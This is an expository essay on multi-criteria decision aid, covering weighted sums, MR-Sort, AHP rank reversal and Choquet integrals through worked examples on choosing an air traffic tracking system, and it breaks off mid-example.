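# Multi-Criteria Decision Aid as a source of transparent models for high-stakes decisions

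## What decision aid is, and what "transparent by design" means

Multi-Criteria Decision Aid (MCDA) is a branch of operations research, the field that applies mathematics to planning and choice in organisations. It deals with decisions between several options when none is best in every respect that matters. An analyst works with the person responsible for the decision to write out, as an explicit formula or a set of rules, how that person weighs these respects against one another. The resulting decision model takes the measurements of an option and produces a score, a rank or a category. The person can check this advice against the formula or rules before acting, and will have to answer for the decision whatever the model recommended.

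In *Decision-aid*, the French operations researchers Roy and Bouyssou list typical cases for decision aid, such as choosing the route of a high-voltage line, the site of a factory or child-care complex, or which of several competing research projects to pursue. They expect much less of it in cases like the American response to the Cuban missile crisis, where the people involved reason in such varied and complex ways that nobody can really control the process.

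A smaller example, from Labreuche's *Towards the Use of Decision Models (Hierarchy of Choquet Integrals)*, is the choice of an air traffic tracking system, which estimates each aircraft's position and heading. Labreuche judges these systems by position error, heading error and completeness (roughly, how much of the traffic they pick up), measured separately for commercial and recreational airplanes. The simplified version below scores three systems from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with numbers invented for illustration.

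| System | Position accuracy | Heading accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

System A is precise about the aircraft it follows but misses many others. System C detects nearly all aircraft but locates them poorly, and System B is middling throughout. The table alone isn't enough to decide which one to buy.

### Options, criteria and models

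A, B and C are the options, which much of the literature calls "alternatives". The decision maker is the person or body whose preferences go into the model and who has the final say. A criterion is a measure for which the decision maker knows which direction is better, such as completeness (more is better) or position error (less is better). Roy and Bouyssou define it as a function that assigns each option a number, so that comparing two options' numbers is enough to compare the options from one point of view.

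Building a criterion already involves choices. Roy and Bouyssou take waiting time as their example. Under one option, waits average 30 units and hardly vary. Under a second, they average 25 but range from 5 to 60. A criterion that records only the average favours the second option, but a decision maker who dreads long waits may reasonably prefer the first. The analyst then needs a criterion that penalises long waits more heavily.

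One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. B would dominate a fourth tracking system that scored 0.5 on every criterion, whatever the buyer cared about, but none of A, B and C dominates another. According to Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, dominance is the only objective information in such a table, and it normally leaves many pairs of options undecided. Comparing those pairs requires the decision maker's preferences.

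Labreuche gives a general form for models that supply the rest. With F for the rule that combines the criteria, it reads:

U(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are an option's raw measurements on the n criteria. Each uᵢ is a marginal value function, a curve that converts one raw measurement into a value between 0 and 1. For position error the curve slopes downwards, so an error of 20 metres might be worth 0.9 and an error of 200 metres 0.3 (these figures are also invented). F is the aggregation function, which turns the n values into one score. The table of tracking systems shows values already converted by such curves.

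Labreuche also requires monotonicity, which means that improving an option on one criterion never lowers its score. In symbols, if vᵢ ≥ vᵢ′ for every i, then F(v) ≥ F(v′). So reducing A's heading error can't lower A's rank. For the same reason, the model never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it, although the two may tie.

Decision makers use such models for three tasks:

- Choosing: picking the best option, or narrowing the field to a few good ones.
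- Ranking: ordering the options from best to worst, possibly with ties.
- Sorting: assigning each option to one of several ordered categories, such as accept, review and reject.

Roy and Bouyssou compare sorting to an ordinary examination and ranking to a competitive one. Everyone can fail an ordinary examination, but a competitive one always puts someone first, even when all the candidates are weak. A buyer who suspects that all three tracking systems are inadequate should therefore sort them rather than rank them. In *Paradigms and Challenges*, Roy gives four categories that would suit most project reviews: go ahead, go ahead after minor changes, go ahead only after major changes, and don't go ahead.

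### Two schools, and why one of them speaks of "aid"

The general form above belongs to the value-function school, which gives every option a number so that any two can be compared. Its standard text is a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, which the MCDM Society's *Short MCDM History* credits with establishing multiattribute value theory as a discipline.

In Europe, Bernard Roy and his colleagues had taken another route in the mid-1960s. Roy came to the subject from practice. *Bernard Roy* (Bouyssou and Vanderpooten, 2019) describes his first career as a consultant, with breakthroughs in graph theory and project scheduling, before he became an academic. In his ELECTRE methods, the analyst compares options two at a time and asks whether there are sufficient grounds for saying that "a is at least as good as b", a relation called outranking. Outranking may hold in one direction, in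 both or in neither, in which case the two options remain incomparable.

In 1975 Roy founded a European working group on multi-criteria decision aid (EWG-MCDA), which still meets twice a year and scheduled its 102nd meeting for Zurich in September 2026. Hüllermeier and Słowiński add to the two schools a third family of models, which consists of "if …, then …" rules. For the tracking systems, one such rule might be "if position accuracy is at least 0.6 and completeness is at least 0.5, then the system is acceptable or better."

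Roy's school insists on the word "aid". In his definition, the analyst uses explicit models to help someone find elements of an answer to a question that arises in a decision process. Afterwards the decision maker is "completely free to behave as he or she sees fit". Roy and Bouyssou speak of prescribing a course of action, but only in the sense that a doctor prescribes treatment, which the patient may ignore.

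Roy bases this modesty on limits to objectivity. The line between feasible and infeasible options is often unclear, and it changes during the study. Data are imprecise, and some of them reflect one person's values. A mathematical model alone can't show that a decision was good, because that also depends on the organisation and culture around the decision. Even a well-defined decision maker has doubts, half-held beliefs and contradictions, which the analyst's questions will change. *Decision-aid and decision-making* (1990) concludes from such limits that a truly scientific foundation for an optimal decision is virtually impossible.

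Hüllermeier and Słowiński use their view of preferences to separate decision *aiding* from decision *making*, a neighbouring school that assumes ideal rationality and looks for the "objectively" best recommendation. In decision aiding, the decision maker and the analyst construct preferences together, rather than the analyst uncovering ones that are already fully formed. If that is right, two competent analysts could leave the same client with somewhat different models, and there might be no fact that shows which is correct.

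### Parameters as the explanation, or an explanation afterwards

A model is "transparent by design" when its own parameters explain its results. If the buyer asks why one tracking system scored higher than another, an analyst using a simple decision model can show the curves and how much each criterion counted, then redo the arithmetic on paper. The explanation matches the computation because both use the same numbers.

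A deep neural network reaches its output through a long chain of steps with a great many parameters, and an individual parameter rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as a deep network is, or if it is proprietary. By that definition, a weighted sum with secret weights is also a black box, so transparency depends on disclosure as well as on the form of the model.

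Researchers usually explain a black box by building something else beside it, such as a simpler model that imitates its outputs or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result. These are called post-hoc explanations. Rudin objects that if the simpler model matched the black box completely, people could use it instead. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. A model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user can't be sure whether the case at hand is one of them.

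Even good agreement on outputs can mislead, because an imitation can reproduce most of a program's outputs from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Saliency maps, in turn, leave out too much. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Both mark the part of the image the network used, but neither shows how the network used it.

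The weight of this objection depends on how the explanation is used. Rudin shows that a post-hoc explanation must contain some error, but not how large the error is, and she accepts that such models can be useful as "summaries of predictions". A summary may be enough for a developer looking for trends, but it is much less useful to a judge deciding one defendant's case. The objection also applies to MCDA models when researchers train one to imitate a neural network, because the MCDA model may misdescribe the network even though anyone can read it.

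Transparency also comes in degrees. Rudin describes a spectrum from models whose variables a reader can follow jointly to models under a light constraint, such as monotonicity. A monotone model can still be unreadable, so although the monotonicity that MCDA models guarantee is useful, their transparency has to come from their readable curves and weights.

### The claim, and two ways of working with data

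*Cutting the Black Box* (Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, 2024) argues for MCDA on the grounds that its models are transparent by design and are meant to capture experts' sophisticated preferences and strategies. The paper acknowledges that these models "hardly deal with low-level, high-dimensional representations", such as the pixels of an image. It says transparency is needed because users have the final say and must be able to judge how far the current case fits the model's premises.

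These assertions need different kinds of evidence. Whether the parameters are readable is largely a mathematical question. Whether they capture an expert's strategy is a question about people, and the word "capture" does not quite fit Roy's view that the strategy partly takes shape during the interviews. The problem with pixels concerns what the inputs mean, since no decision maker thinks a brighter pixel is better.

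It also has to do with where MCDA models come from. Labreuche sums up the usual MCDA material as "small & consistent data" and the usual machine-learning material as a "large & noisy dataset". In the second part of their survey, Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) go through the contrast point by point, taking preference learning (the branch of machine learning that infers preferences from data) as the counterpart of MCDA. The main differences are these:

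| | MCDA | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | One decision maker or a known group | A whole population |
| Inputs | Criteria built for the decision | Features, often many and generic |
| Amount of data | A small set of judgements | Often very large datasets |
| Flaws in the data | Inconsistencies, open to correction | Random noise |
| Assumptions in the model | Strong | Often weak, with volume to compensate |
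| Test of success | The decision maker's satisfaction | Accuracy on data held back from training |

MCDA datasets are small because people get tired of answering questions. They are also cleaner, because an analyst who finds that two answers contradict each other can go back and ask. Nobody can do this with a million clicks on a website, and machine learning treats the contradictions as noise. The inputs also differ. Hüllermeier and Słowiński mention a red wine described by its acidity, chlorides, density and sulphates. A learning algorithm can use these numbers directly. In MCDA, somebody would first have to turn them into criteria, since a higher density doesn't make a wine better or worse.

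Hüllermeier and Słowiński consider an experimental comparison of the two fields' end results meaningless because the fields judge success so differently. They argue that the fields have no common context of use and that there is no objective truth for either to reach. MCDA analysts instead test a recommendation by varying the parameters within their range of uncertainty and checking whether it changes. Their argument against comparison seems right for a single buyer choosing among three tracking systems. It is less convincing when someone fits an MCDA model to thousands of labelled cases, because accuracy is then easy to measure on held-back labels.

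Researchers now learn preferences from data in this way. For example, *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) proposes a method for sorting problems in which an algorithm must discover the preferences without further intervention from the decision maker. The model keeps its form, but its parameters no longer come from the conversation that gave them their authority. If a bank fits a sorting model to ten thousand old loan files, it may get readable weights, but it would still be unclear whose preferences they are, since many loan officers with different habits produced the files. For such mixed populations, Hüllermeier and Słowiński make the preferences depend on the properties of the individuals as well as on those of the options.

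## Scoring and sorting options by weighted criteria

The most basic decision model adds up points. An analyst gives each criterion a marginal value function and a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and scores an option x by

U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

This is the additive value model. Analysts often build its curves from straight segments. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* divides each criterion's range into equal intervals, finds a value for each boundary and draws straight lines between them. With enough intervals, these lines can come close to any curve. On the earlier curve for position error, a straight segment from 20 metres (0.9) to 200 metres (0.3) gives an error of 110 metres a value of 0.6.

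Suppose the buyer of the tracking system puts a weight of 0.4 on position accuracy, 0.2 on heading accuracy and 0.4 on completeness (again invented numbers). The scores are then:

- A: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.60
- B: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.60
- C: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.58

A and B tie at 0.60, and C scores 0.58. The analyst can also see how much each criterion contributes, since 0.36 of A's score comes from position accuracy and 0.36 of C's comes from completeness. To sort the options into categories instead of ranking them, the analyst sets a minimum score for each category. If the minimum for "accept" is 0.59, A and B pass and C fails.

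### What a weight means

With these weights, a gain of 0.1 on position accuracy is worth as much as a gain of 0.2 on heading accuracy, because each adds 0.04 to the score. The weights therefore set how much gain on one scale makes up for a loss on another, and they have to change when a scale changes.

Suppose the buyer learns that no system on the market has a position error above 200 metres, and redraws the curve so that 200 metres is worth 0 instead of 0.3. The old range from 0.3 to 1 now stretches from 0 to 1. To preserve the buyer's preferences, the analyst must multiply the weight on position accuracy by 0.7. After rescaling to sum to 1, the three weights are about 0.32, 0.23 and 0.45. Position accuracy used to have the same weight as completeness and now has a clearly lower one, although the buyer's preferences haven't changed.

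"How important is position accuracy to you?" is a poor question because the answer depends on the range of accuracy being considered, which the question leaves out. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, considers asking people directly for weights difficult and unreliable, partly because the same weights mean different things in different models. She recommends asking people to judge options instead, so that an analyst can infer the weights from their judgements.

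### Independence, and the problem of balance

The sum requires preferential independence, which means that if two options are equal on some criteria, the level at which they are equal must not affect which option is preferred. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a ceteris paribus principle, under which one can ignore any criterion on which the two options tie. For example, suppose two systems have the same completeness, but one scores 0.9 on position and 0.3 on heading, while the other scores 0.5 and 0.8. A buyer who prefers the first when both have a completeness of 0.2 must still prefer it when both have 0.9.

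People's preferences don't always satisfy independence, which requires that the trade-off between two criteria not depend on the others. *Data-driven preference learning methods* uses the example of a computer judged on its number of processor cores, processor speed and price. Machines with many cores usually have fast processors too, so the two together should add less than the sum of their separate contributions. Someone who agrees will pay less for extra cores in a fast machine than in a slow one, so her trade-off between cores and price depends on speed. According to Abastante, Corrente and colleagues (2017), in *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral*, most MCDA methods assume independence even though it evidently doesn't always hold in real applications.

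The weighted sum also can't represent a preference for balance. A and B tie, although many buyers would prefer B because it has no serious weakness. A small change in the weights could put B ahead, but it wouldn't express that preference. For example, a fourth system exactly halfway between A and C, at (0.6, 0.65, 0.55), would score the average of A's and C's scores under any weights, so it could never beat both.

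An analyst could instead reshape the curves by replacing every value with its square root, which makes the lower part of each scale count for more. This raises B to 0.77, while A and C score 0.74. The buyer gets the answer she wanted, but for a different reason, because the change treats low values as more serious on each criterion separately. An improvement in completeness from 0.2 to 0.6 still adds the same amount whether the rest of the system is excellent or poor. Making that amount depend on the other criteria requires a model with interaction between criteria.

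### Sorting by majority and veto

ELECTRE TRI, a sorting method that Yu proposed in 1992, belongs to the outranking school, which doesn't add up values. The analyst defines the border between two categories with a limit profile, which sets a level on each criterion. An option enters the higher category if it outranks the profile.

ELECTRE TRI grades how strongly each criterion supports the claim that an option is at least as good as the profile that marks a category's boundary. An option slightly below the profile on one criterion gets full credit there, and one further below gets partial credit. If the option is far below, that criterion starts to count against the whole claim. Ersek Uyanık counts 3n + np + 1 parameters for n criteria and p categories. The tracking systems, with three criteria and only two categories ("accept" and "reject"), therefore require 16.

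A simplified form, MR-Sort (for "majority rule sorting"), replaces the grades with a yes or no on each criterion. It accepts an option x if

the sum of wᵢ over all criteria with xᵢ ≥ bᵢ is at least λ

where b is the limit profile and λ is the required majority. Strictly, the name belongs to this version without vetoes. Analysts can add a veto, a level on a criterion below which they reject the option regardless of its other merits. MR-Sort needs seven parameters for the tracking systems, or ten with a veto on each criterion. For more than two categories, the analyst adds more profiles, and an option goes into the highest category whose lower profile it satisfies.

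With the same weights as before, a profile of 0.5 on every criterion and a majority of 0.6, all three systems pass. System A reaches 0.5 on position and heading, whose weights add up to exactly 0.6. B reaches 0.5 on every criterion. C reaches it on heading and completeness, whose weights also add up to 0.6. If the buyer adds a veto below 0.25, A's completeness of 0.2 rules it out, while C still passes because its position accuracy is 0.3.

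In MR-Sort, the weights matter only in determining which groups of criteria reach the majority. Here any two criteria do, so heading accuracy has as much voting power as position accuracy despite having half the weight. If the buyer gave each criterion a weight of one third, any two would still be enough, and MR-Sort would sort every possible system exactly as before. In the weighted sum, the same change would alter the scores and could alter the ranking.

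Some voting rules cannot be represented by weights. Suppose a buyer has four criteria and accepts a system that does well on both position and heading, on completeness for both commercial and recreational aircraft, or on any three criteria. She rejects a system that does well only on position and commercial completeness, or only on heading and recreational completeness. If λ is the total weight needed for acceptance, the weights of the two accepted pairs must add up to at least 2λ, and those of the two rejected pairs to less than 2λ. But both totals are the sum of the same four weights, so no such weights exist. The more general Non-Compensatory Sorting model, which Bouyssou and Marchant characterised in 2007, can represent this rule by listing the sufficient groups of criteria directly.

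### What a strong criterion can make up for

Two more invented systems show the difference between adding and voting. D has perfect position accuracy but falls slightly short of the profile on the other two criteria. E only just meets the profile on two criteria and is exactly at the veto level on the third, which is still allowed.

| System | Position, heading, completeness | Weighted sum | Weight of criteria at 0.5 or above | MR-Sort with veto |
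|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.6 | Reject |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.0 | Accept |
| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.6 | Accept |
| D | 1.0, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.4 | Reject |
| E | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.6 | Accept |

D has the highest weighted sum but fails under MR-Sort, while E has the lowest and passes. In the additive model, D's surplus on position offsets its shortfalls at a fixed rate. MR-Sort uses only whether each score reaches the profile, so a position accuracy of 1.0 counts the same as 0.5, and a score of 0.25 counts the same as 0.49.

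This makes MR-Sort abrupt near the profile. If C's heading accuracy slipped from 0.50 to 0.49, its weighted sum would fall by only 0.002, but MR-Sort would reject it. Full ELECTRE TRI is less abrupt because it gives graded credit, but it needs more parameters and its formula is much harder to explain. A buyer with real minimum standards may be happy with the abruptness, but it is harder to defend if somebody picked 0.5 for the profile only because it was a convenient round number.

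### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) also ends in a weighted sum, but it derives both the weights and the values from pairwise comparisons. In the procedure Abastante and colleagues describe, the decision maker compares every pair of options on each criterion, says which is better and rates the strength of the preference from 1 (indifferent) through 3 (moderately preferred), 5 (strongly) and 7 (very strongly) to 9 (extremely). Comparing the criteria in the same way gives the weights.

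The answers go into a square table, or matrix. If A gets a 3 against B, then B gets 1/3 against A. When the answers are perfectly consistent, every column of the matrix contains the same proportions, and these are the options' priorities, meaning their values on that criterion. Consistency requires the ratios to multiply. If A is 3 times as good as B, and B is 3 times as good as C, then A must be 9 times as good as C. Real answers seldom fit, so Saaty takes the principal eigenvector of the matrix, a set of priorities that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, λmax. For n options, λmax equals n when the answers are consistent and is larger otherwise. Saaty measures the excess with a consistency index:

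CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

The consistency ratio is CI divided by its average for randomly filled matrices of the same size. Saaty recommends that the decision maker revise the answers if the ratio exceeds 10%. Suppose the buyer answers "moderately preferred" (a 3 on Saaty's scale) for A over B, B over C and A over C. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the first two imply a 9 for A over C. λmax is about 3.14 and CI about 0.068. Saaty's random average for three options is 0.58, so the ratio is about 12% and the buyer should reconsider the answers. The ratio only measures whether the answers agree with one another, so a buyer who had misunderstood the criterion could still get a perfect score.

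AHP can also require many comparisons. Three tracking systems on three criteria need only 12, but the number grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Abastante and colleagues had to evaluate 21 social housing projects in the Piedmont region of Italy. Nine of their ten criteria had no numerical scale, and comparing all pairs of projects on those nine would have required 1,890 judgements, or more than 31 hours at one a minute. Instead, they asked experts to rate the projects directly and to make AHP comparisons only between a few reference ratings, then interpolated the rest.

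In a test of the shortcut, about 100 students estimated the areas of ten geometric figures. The group using it did better than the group using ordinary AHP. However, areas have right answers, so the test measures how accurately people judge sizes more than it measures their preferences.

### A worked rank reversal

The best-known objection to AHP is rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. Belton and Gear demonstrated it in 1983. The tracking systems can show how it happens. To keep the example small, leave out B and heading accuracy, and give position accuracy and completeness a weight of 0.5 each. The buyer judges A 3 times as good as C on position, and C 4 times as good as A on completeness. In its original form, AHP scales the priorities on each criterion to sum to 1:

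| | Position | Completeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |

C wins. Now a second dealer offers the very same system C under another name. The buyer's judgements about A and C stay as they were, and she judges the copy equal to C on both criteria:

| | Position | Completeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.356 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.322 |
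| Copy of C | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.322 |

With the copy of C added, A ranks first. The priorities on each criterion must still sum to 1, so adding the copy reduces the other options' priorities. The reduction is largest on completeness, where C is strong. C's lead over A on completeness shrinks from 0.60 to 0.33, while A's lead on position shrinks only from 0.50 to 0.40.

This is another case of the exchange-rate problem, because adding the copy changed the scales but left the weights at 0.5. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes such reversals to a missing link between normalisation and weighting. The buyer can restore the link by changing the weights to about 0.41 for position and 0.59 for completeness. C then beats A by the same ratio as before the copy was added.

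A simpler repair is to divide each priority by the highest one on the same criterion instead of by the sum. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces this method to Belton and Gear themselves, and AHP users call it the ideal mode. A then scores 0.625 and C scores 0.667, with or without the copy. A new option that beats all the others on some criterion can still reverse the ranking, because it changes the divisor.

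Saaty and Vargas answered that a reversal isn't necessarily a fault, since a new option may change the context of the decision. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, contrast this reply with James Dyer's criticism that many reversals violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option shouldn't affect the preference between two others. The reply has some force, since a buyer might learn from a new system that much better completeness is possible and think less of the old ones. But *Pairwise Aggregated Hierarchical Analysis* points out that the original AHP can reverse a ranking even when the comparisons are strictly consistent and the new option brings no relevant information. The copy of C is such a case, and a buyer would struggle to defend switching to A because of it.

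Mazurek and Calvo found another kind of reversal in a NASA procedure for ranking 20 capabilities of a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts only marked which of two capabilities was more important, or that they were equal. NASA's manual assigns "more important" a value of 2. For the first six capabilities, this value puts trash removal just above a room table (0.163 against 0.162), with an acceptable consistency ratio of 8%. If "more important" counts as 6 instead, the same answers put the table above trash removal (0.147 against 0.137).

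Saaty's test gives some protection here. The consistency ratio for the version with 6, calculated back from the published priorities, is roughly 60%, far above his limit. Still, the astronauts' answers give no reason to choose 2 over 3 or any other number. Mazurek and Calvo show that this reversal can't happen if the analyst computes priorities as the geometric mean of each row of the matrix. Strengthening all the preferences in the same proportion raises every entry to some power k, which raises every priority to the power k and leaves their order unchanged. In the NASA case, the geometric mean gives the table and trash removal the same priority throughout.

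### When methods disagree

A sceptic can object that if the advice depends on the analyst's preferred method, a transparent calculation may only make an arbitrary choice look rigorous. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) note that different methods often give different answers to the same problem. The weighted sum ties A with B for first place, while MR-Sort with a veto rejects A. In 1989 Triantaphyllou and Mann used several of the methods to decide which method was best, and each ranked a method other than itself first.

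The usual defence is that the methods suit buyers with different preferences. The weighted sum suits a buyer who will accept any weakness if the strengths elsewhere are large enough. MR-Sort with a veto suits one who wants an option to meet a standard on most criteria and would reject it outright for some failures. Both attitudes are reasonable, and an analyst can ask the buyer which she holds with a question such as "Could excellent position accuracy ever make up for A's poor completeness?" Her answer gives a reason to choose one model before anyone computes a result. On this view, if the methods disagree, the buyer still has an important decision to make about whether strengths can make up for serious weaknesses.

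This defence works well for the weighted sum and MR-Sort, because each corresponds to a preference that someone could hold and state. It works less well for the AHP reversal, because the original normalisation implies "I prefer C to A unless a second dealer also sells C", which hardly anyone would say. The defence also assumes that the analyst asks about the buyer's preferences before choosing a method. An analyst who always uses the same software will make that choice for the buyer without either of them noticing.

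### Explaining a recommendation by swaps

Even when the model fits, a table of weights and curves may not convince the people affected by the decision. Belahcene and colleagues argue that the model technically contains all the information behind a recommendation, but in a format unlikely to suit presentation. They propose explaining the recommendation through a chain of small comparisons, each of which a person can check without seeing any weights.

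The idea comes from the "even swaps" method of Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, and the choice between B and C illustrates it. C scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.9). Raising its position accuracy by 0.3 and lowering its completeness by 0.3 gives an imaginary system at (0.6, 0.5, 0.6). If the buyer considers this a fair exchange, as her equal weights on the two criteria imply, the imaginary system is exactly as good as C. B matches the imaginary system on position and completeness and scores higher on heading, so B is better than C.

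Fair exchanges require precise preferences, which an analyst often doesn't have. Belahcene and colleagues therefore look for conclusions that hold under every additive model compatible with the decision maker's past answers, and they only require each step to go from a better option to a worse one. These steps are preference swaps. In their example, somebody is choosing between two offices:

| | Commute | Gym | Size | Cost |
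|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office x | 45 minutes | No | 450 m² | €5,000 |
| Office y | 15 minutes | Yes | 180 m² | €12,500 |

The client's earlier comparisons used just two levels for each criterion, such as 50 or 15 minutes of commuting. They amount to three statements:

- Low cost matters at least as much as a gym and a large office together.
- A gym and a large office together matter at least as much as a short commute.
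- A short commute and a large office together matter at least as much as a gym and low cost together.

The client's first two comparisons imply that low cost outweighs a short commute. Low cost can therefore replace the short commute in the third comparison, where it then appears on both sides and cancels out. This shows that a large office outweighs a gym. Both conclusions also hold for the real offices, because their differences in size and cost are larger than those in the client's comparisons, and their difference in commute is smaller.

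The explanation now takes two steps. First, office x is better than an imaginary office with y's commute and cost but x's 450 m² and no gym, because x's lower cost outweighs its longer commute. Second, the imaginary office is better than y because its extra space outweighs y's gym. The client considers only two criteria at each step.

Some sound recommendations can't be explained this way. When the earlier comparisons use two levels per criterion, the method must pair each disadvantage with a separate advantage that outweighs it. The client's answers also imply that a short commute, a gym and a large office together outweigh low cost, but not that any one of the three does so alone, so there is no chain of two-criterion swaps to show her.

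Long chains can also be a problem. With two levels per criterion, a chain never needs more than n/2 + 2 options, counting the two real ones and rounding n/2 down. Belahcene and colleagues prove that with more levels, the shortest chain can be arbitrarily long, even for three criteria. The cancelling also depends on preferential independence, so a buyer who cares about balance might reject a step that is valid under the additive model.

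They had not yet tested whether people find such chains convincing, and expected the answer to vary with the setting. Someone defending an important decision before a committee may want a different explanation from someone deciding for herself.

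## Criteria that interact, and how the Choquet integral combines them

Two criteria are enough to prove that a weighted sum can't represent a preference for balance.

*Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues) considers a decision maker who prefers an option with values (0.4, 0.4) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weighted sum whose weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 gives these options scores of 0.4, w₁ and w₂, respectively. The balanced option scores highest only if both weights are below 0.4, but then they add up to less than 0.8 instead of 1. So no weighted sum fits these preferences.

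An additive model with square-root curves could still represent the preferences here, but no additive model can represent some other preferences, whatever its curves. *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a house buyer who considers access to a main road, to public transport and to the city centre. She would use public transport mainly to reach the centre, so a house near either public transport or the centre is as good to her as a house near both, and better than a house near neither.

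In an additive model, the first statement means that being near public transport adds nothing when the centre is close. It must then also add nothing when the centre is far away, because a criterion's contribution never depends on the others. By the same reasoning, being near the centre adds nothing. But then a house near one of them would be no better than a house near neither, which contradicts the second statement.

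### A weight for every group of criteria

The way out is to give weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. A capacity, also known as a fuzzy measure, is a function μ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every subset of the set N of all criteria. It has to meet two conditions:

- μ(∅) = 0 and μ(N) = 1, so no criteria weigh nothing and all of them together weigh 1.
- If A is contained in B, then μ(A) ≤ μ(B), so adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight.

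The number μ(S) is the score of an option that has value 1 on the criteria in S and 0 on all the others. With n criteria there are 2ⁿ subsets. The first condition fixes two of the weights, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 to choose, or 6 for three criteria and 1,022 for ten.

The Choquet integral extends these weights to options with values between 0 and 1. Sort the option's values from lowest to highest, a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍ₙ₎, and let Sᵢ be the set of criteria that hold the i-th value in this order and the ones after it. Then

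C(a) = a₍₁₎μ(S₁) + (a₍₂₎ − a₍₁₎)μ(S₂) + … + (a₍ₙ₎ − a₍ₙ₋₁₎)μ(Sₙ)

The formula splits the scale into intervals at the criteria's values. Every criterion reaches the lowest value, so the first interval counts in full (S₁ is N, and μ(N) = 1). The formula weights each later interval by μ of the set of criteria that reach its upper end.

For (0.4, 0.4), the first stretch covers the whole option, so the score is 0.4. For (1, 0), the first stretch has length 0 and the second has length 1, so the score is μ({1}). The balanced option therefore beats the other two whenever each criterion alone weighs less than 0.4. This is possible because the two single weights no longer have to add up to 1. If they do, or more generally if every group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, the Choquet integral reduces to the weighted sum.

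The Choquet integral is monotone, and an option with the same value on every criterion gets that value as its score. Gustave Choquet published the theory of capacities in 1953. *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model* (Mayag and Bouyssou, 2019) states that the integral first spread through research on decisions under uncertainty, and that Michel Grabisch's work then made it popular in MCDA.

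They also point out that the Choquet integral requires commensurate scales, meaning that the same number must stand for the same satisfaction on each criterion. The integral sorts the values, so it has to compare, for example, a position accuracy of 0.6 with a completeness of 0.7. A weighted sum makes no such comparison, so when the buyer redrew her curve for position error, the analyst could preserve her preferences by changing the weights. With a Choquet integral, the redrawn curve would change which of two values is lower, and in general no new capacity could undo that. Mayag and Bouyssou report that there is no consensus on exactly what commensurateness means or how to test it.

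### Minimum and maximum terms

Nobody wants to choose 1,022 weights, so analysts often let only single criteria and pairs carry weight. The result is a 2-additive Choquet integral. Bresson and colleagues write it as a sum of three kinds of terms:

C(u) = Σ wᵢuᵢ + Σ pᵢⱼ min(uᵢ, uⱼ) + Σ qᵢⱼ max(uᵢ, uⱼ)

The second and third sums run over all pairs of criteria. All the weights are at least 0, which guarantees monotonicity, and they add up to 1.

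A minimum term expresses complementarity, because raising the better of the two values doesn't change the term. A maximum term expresses substitutability, also called redundancy, because a second good value adds nothing to the first. Labreuche associates minimum terms with a veto and maximum terms with a favour. The house buyer's accessibility score is ½ × road + ½ × max(public transport, centre), which gives the same score to a house near the centre, near public transport or near both, and a lower score to a house near neither. Processor cores and processor speed, in the computer example from the previous section, are also substitutable.

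For the tracking systems, suppose the buyer considers position accuracy and completeness complementary, since precise positions are of limited use if half the traffic is missing. The analyst gives each criterion a weight of 0.2 and puts the remaining 0.4 on the minimum of position and completeness (invented numbers again):

- A: 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46
- B: 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.60
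- C: 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.46

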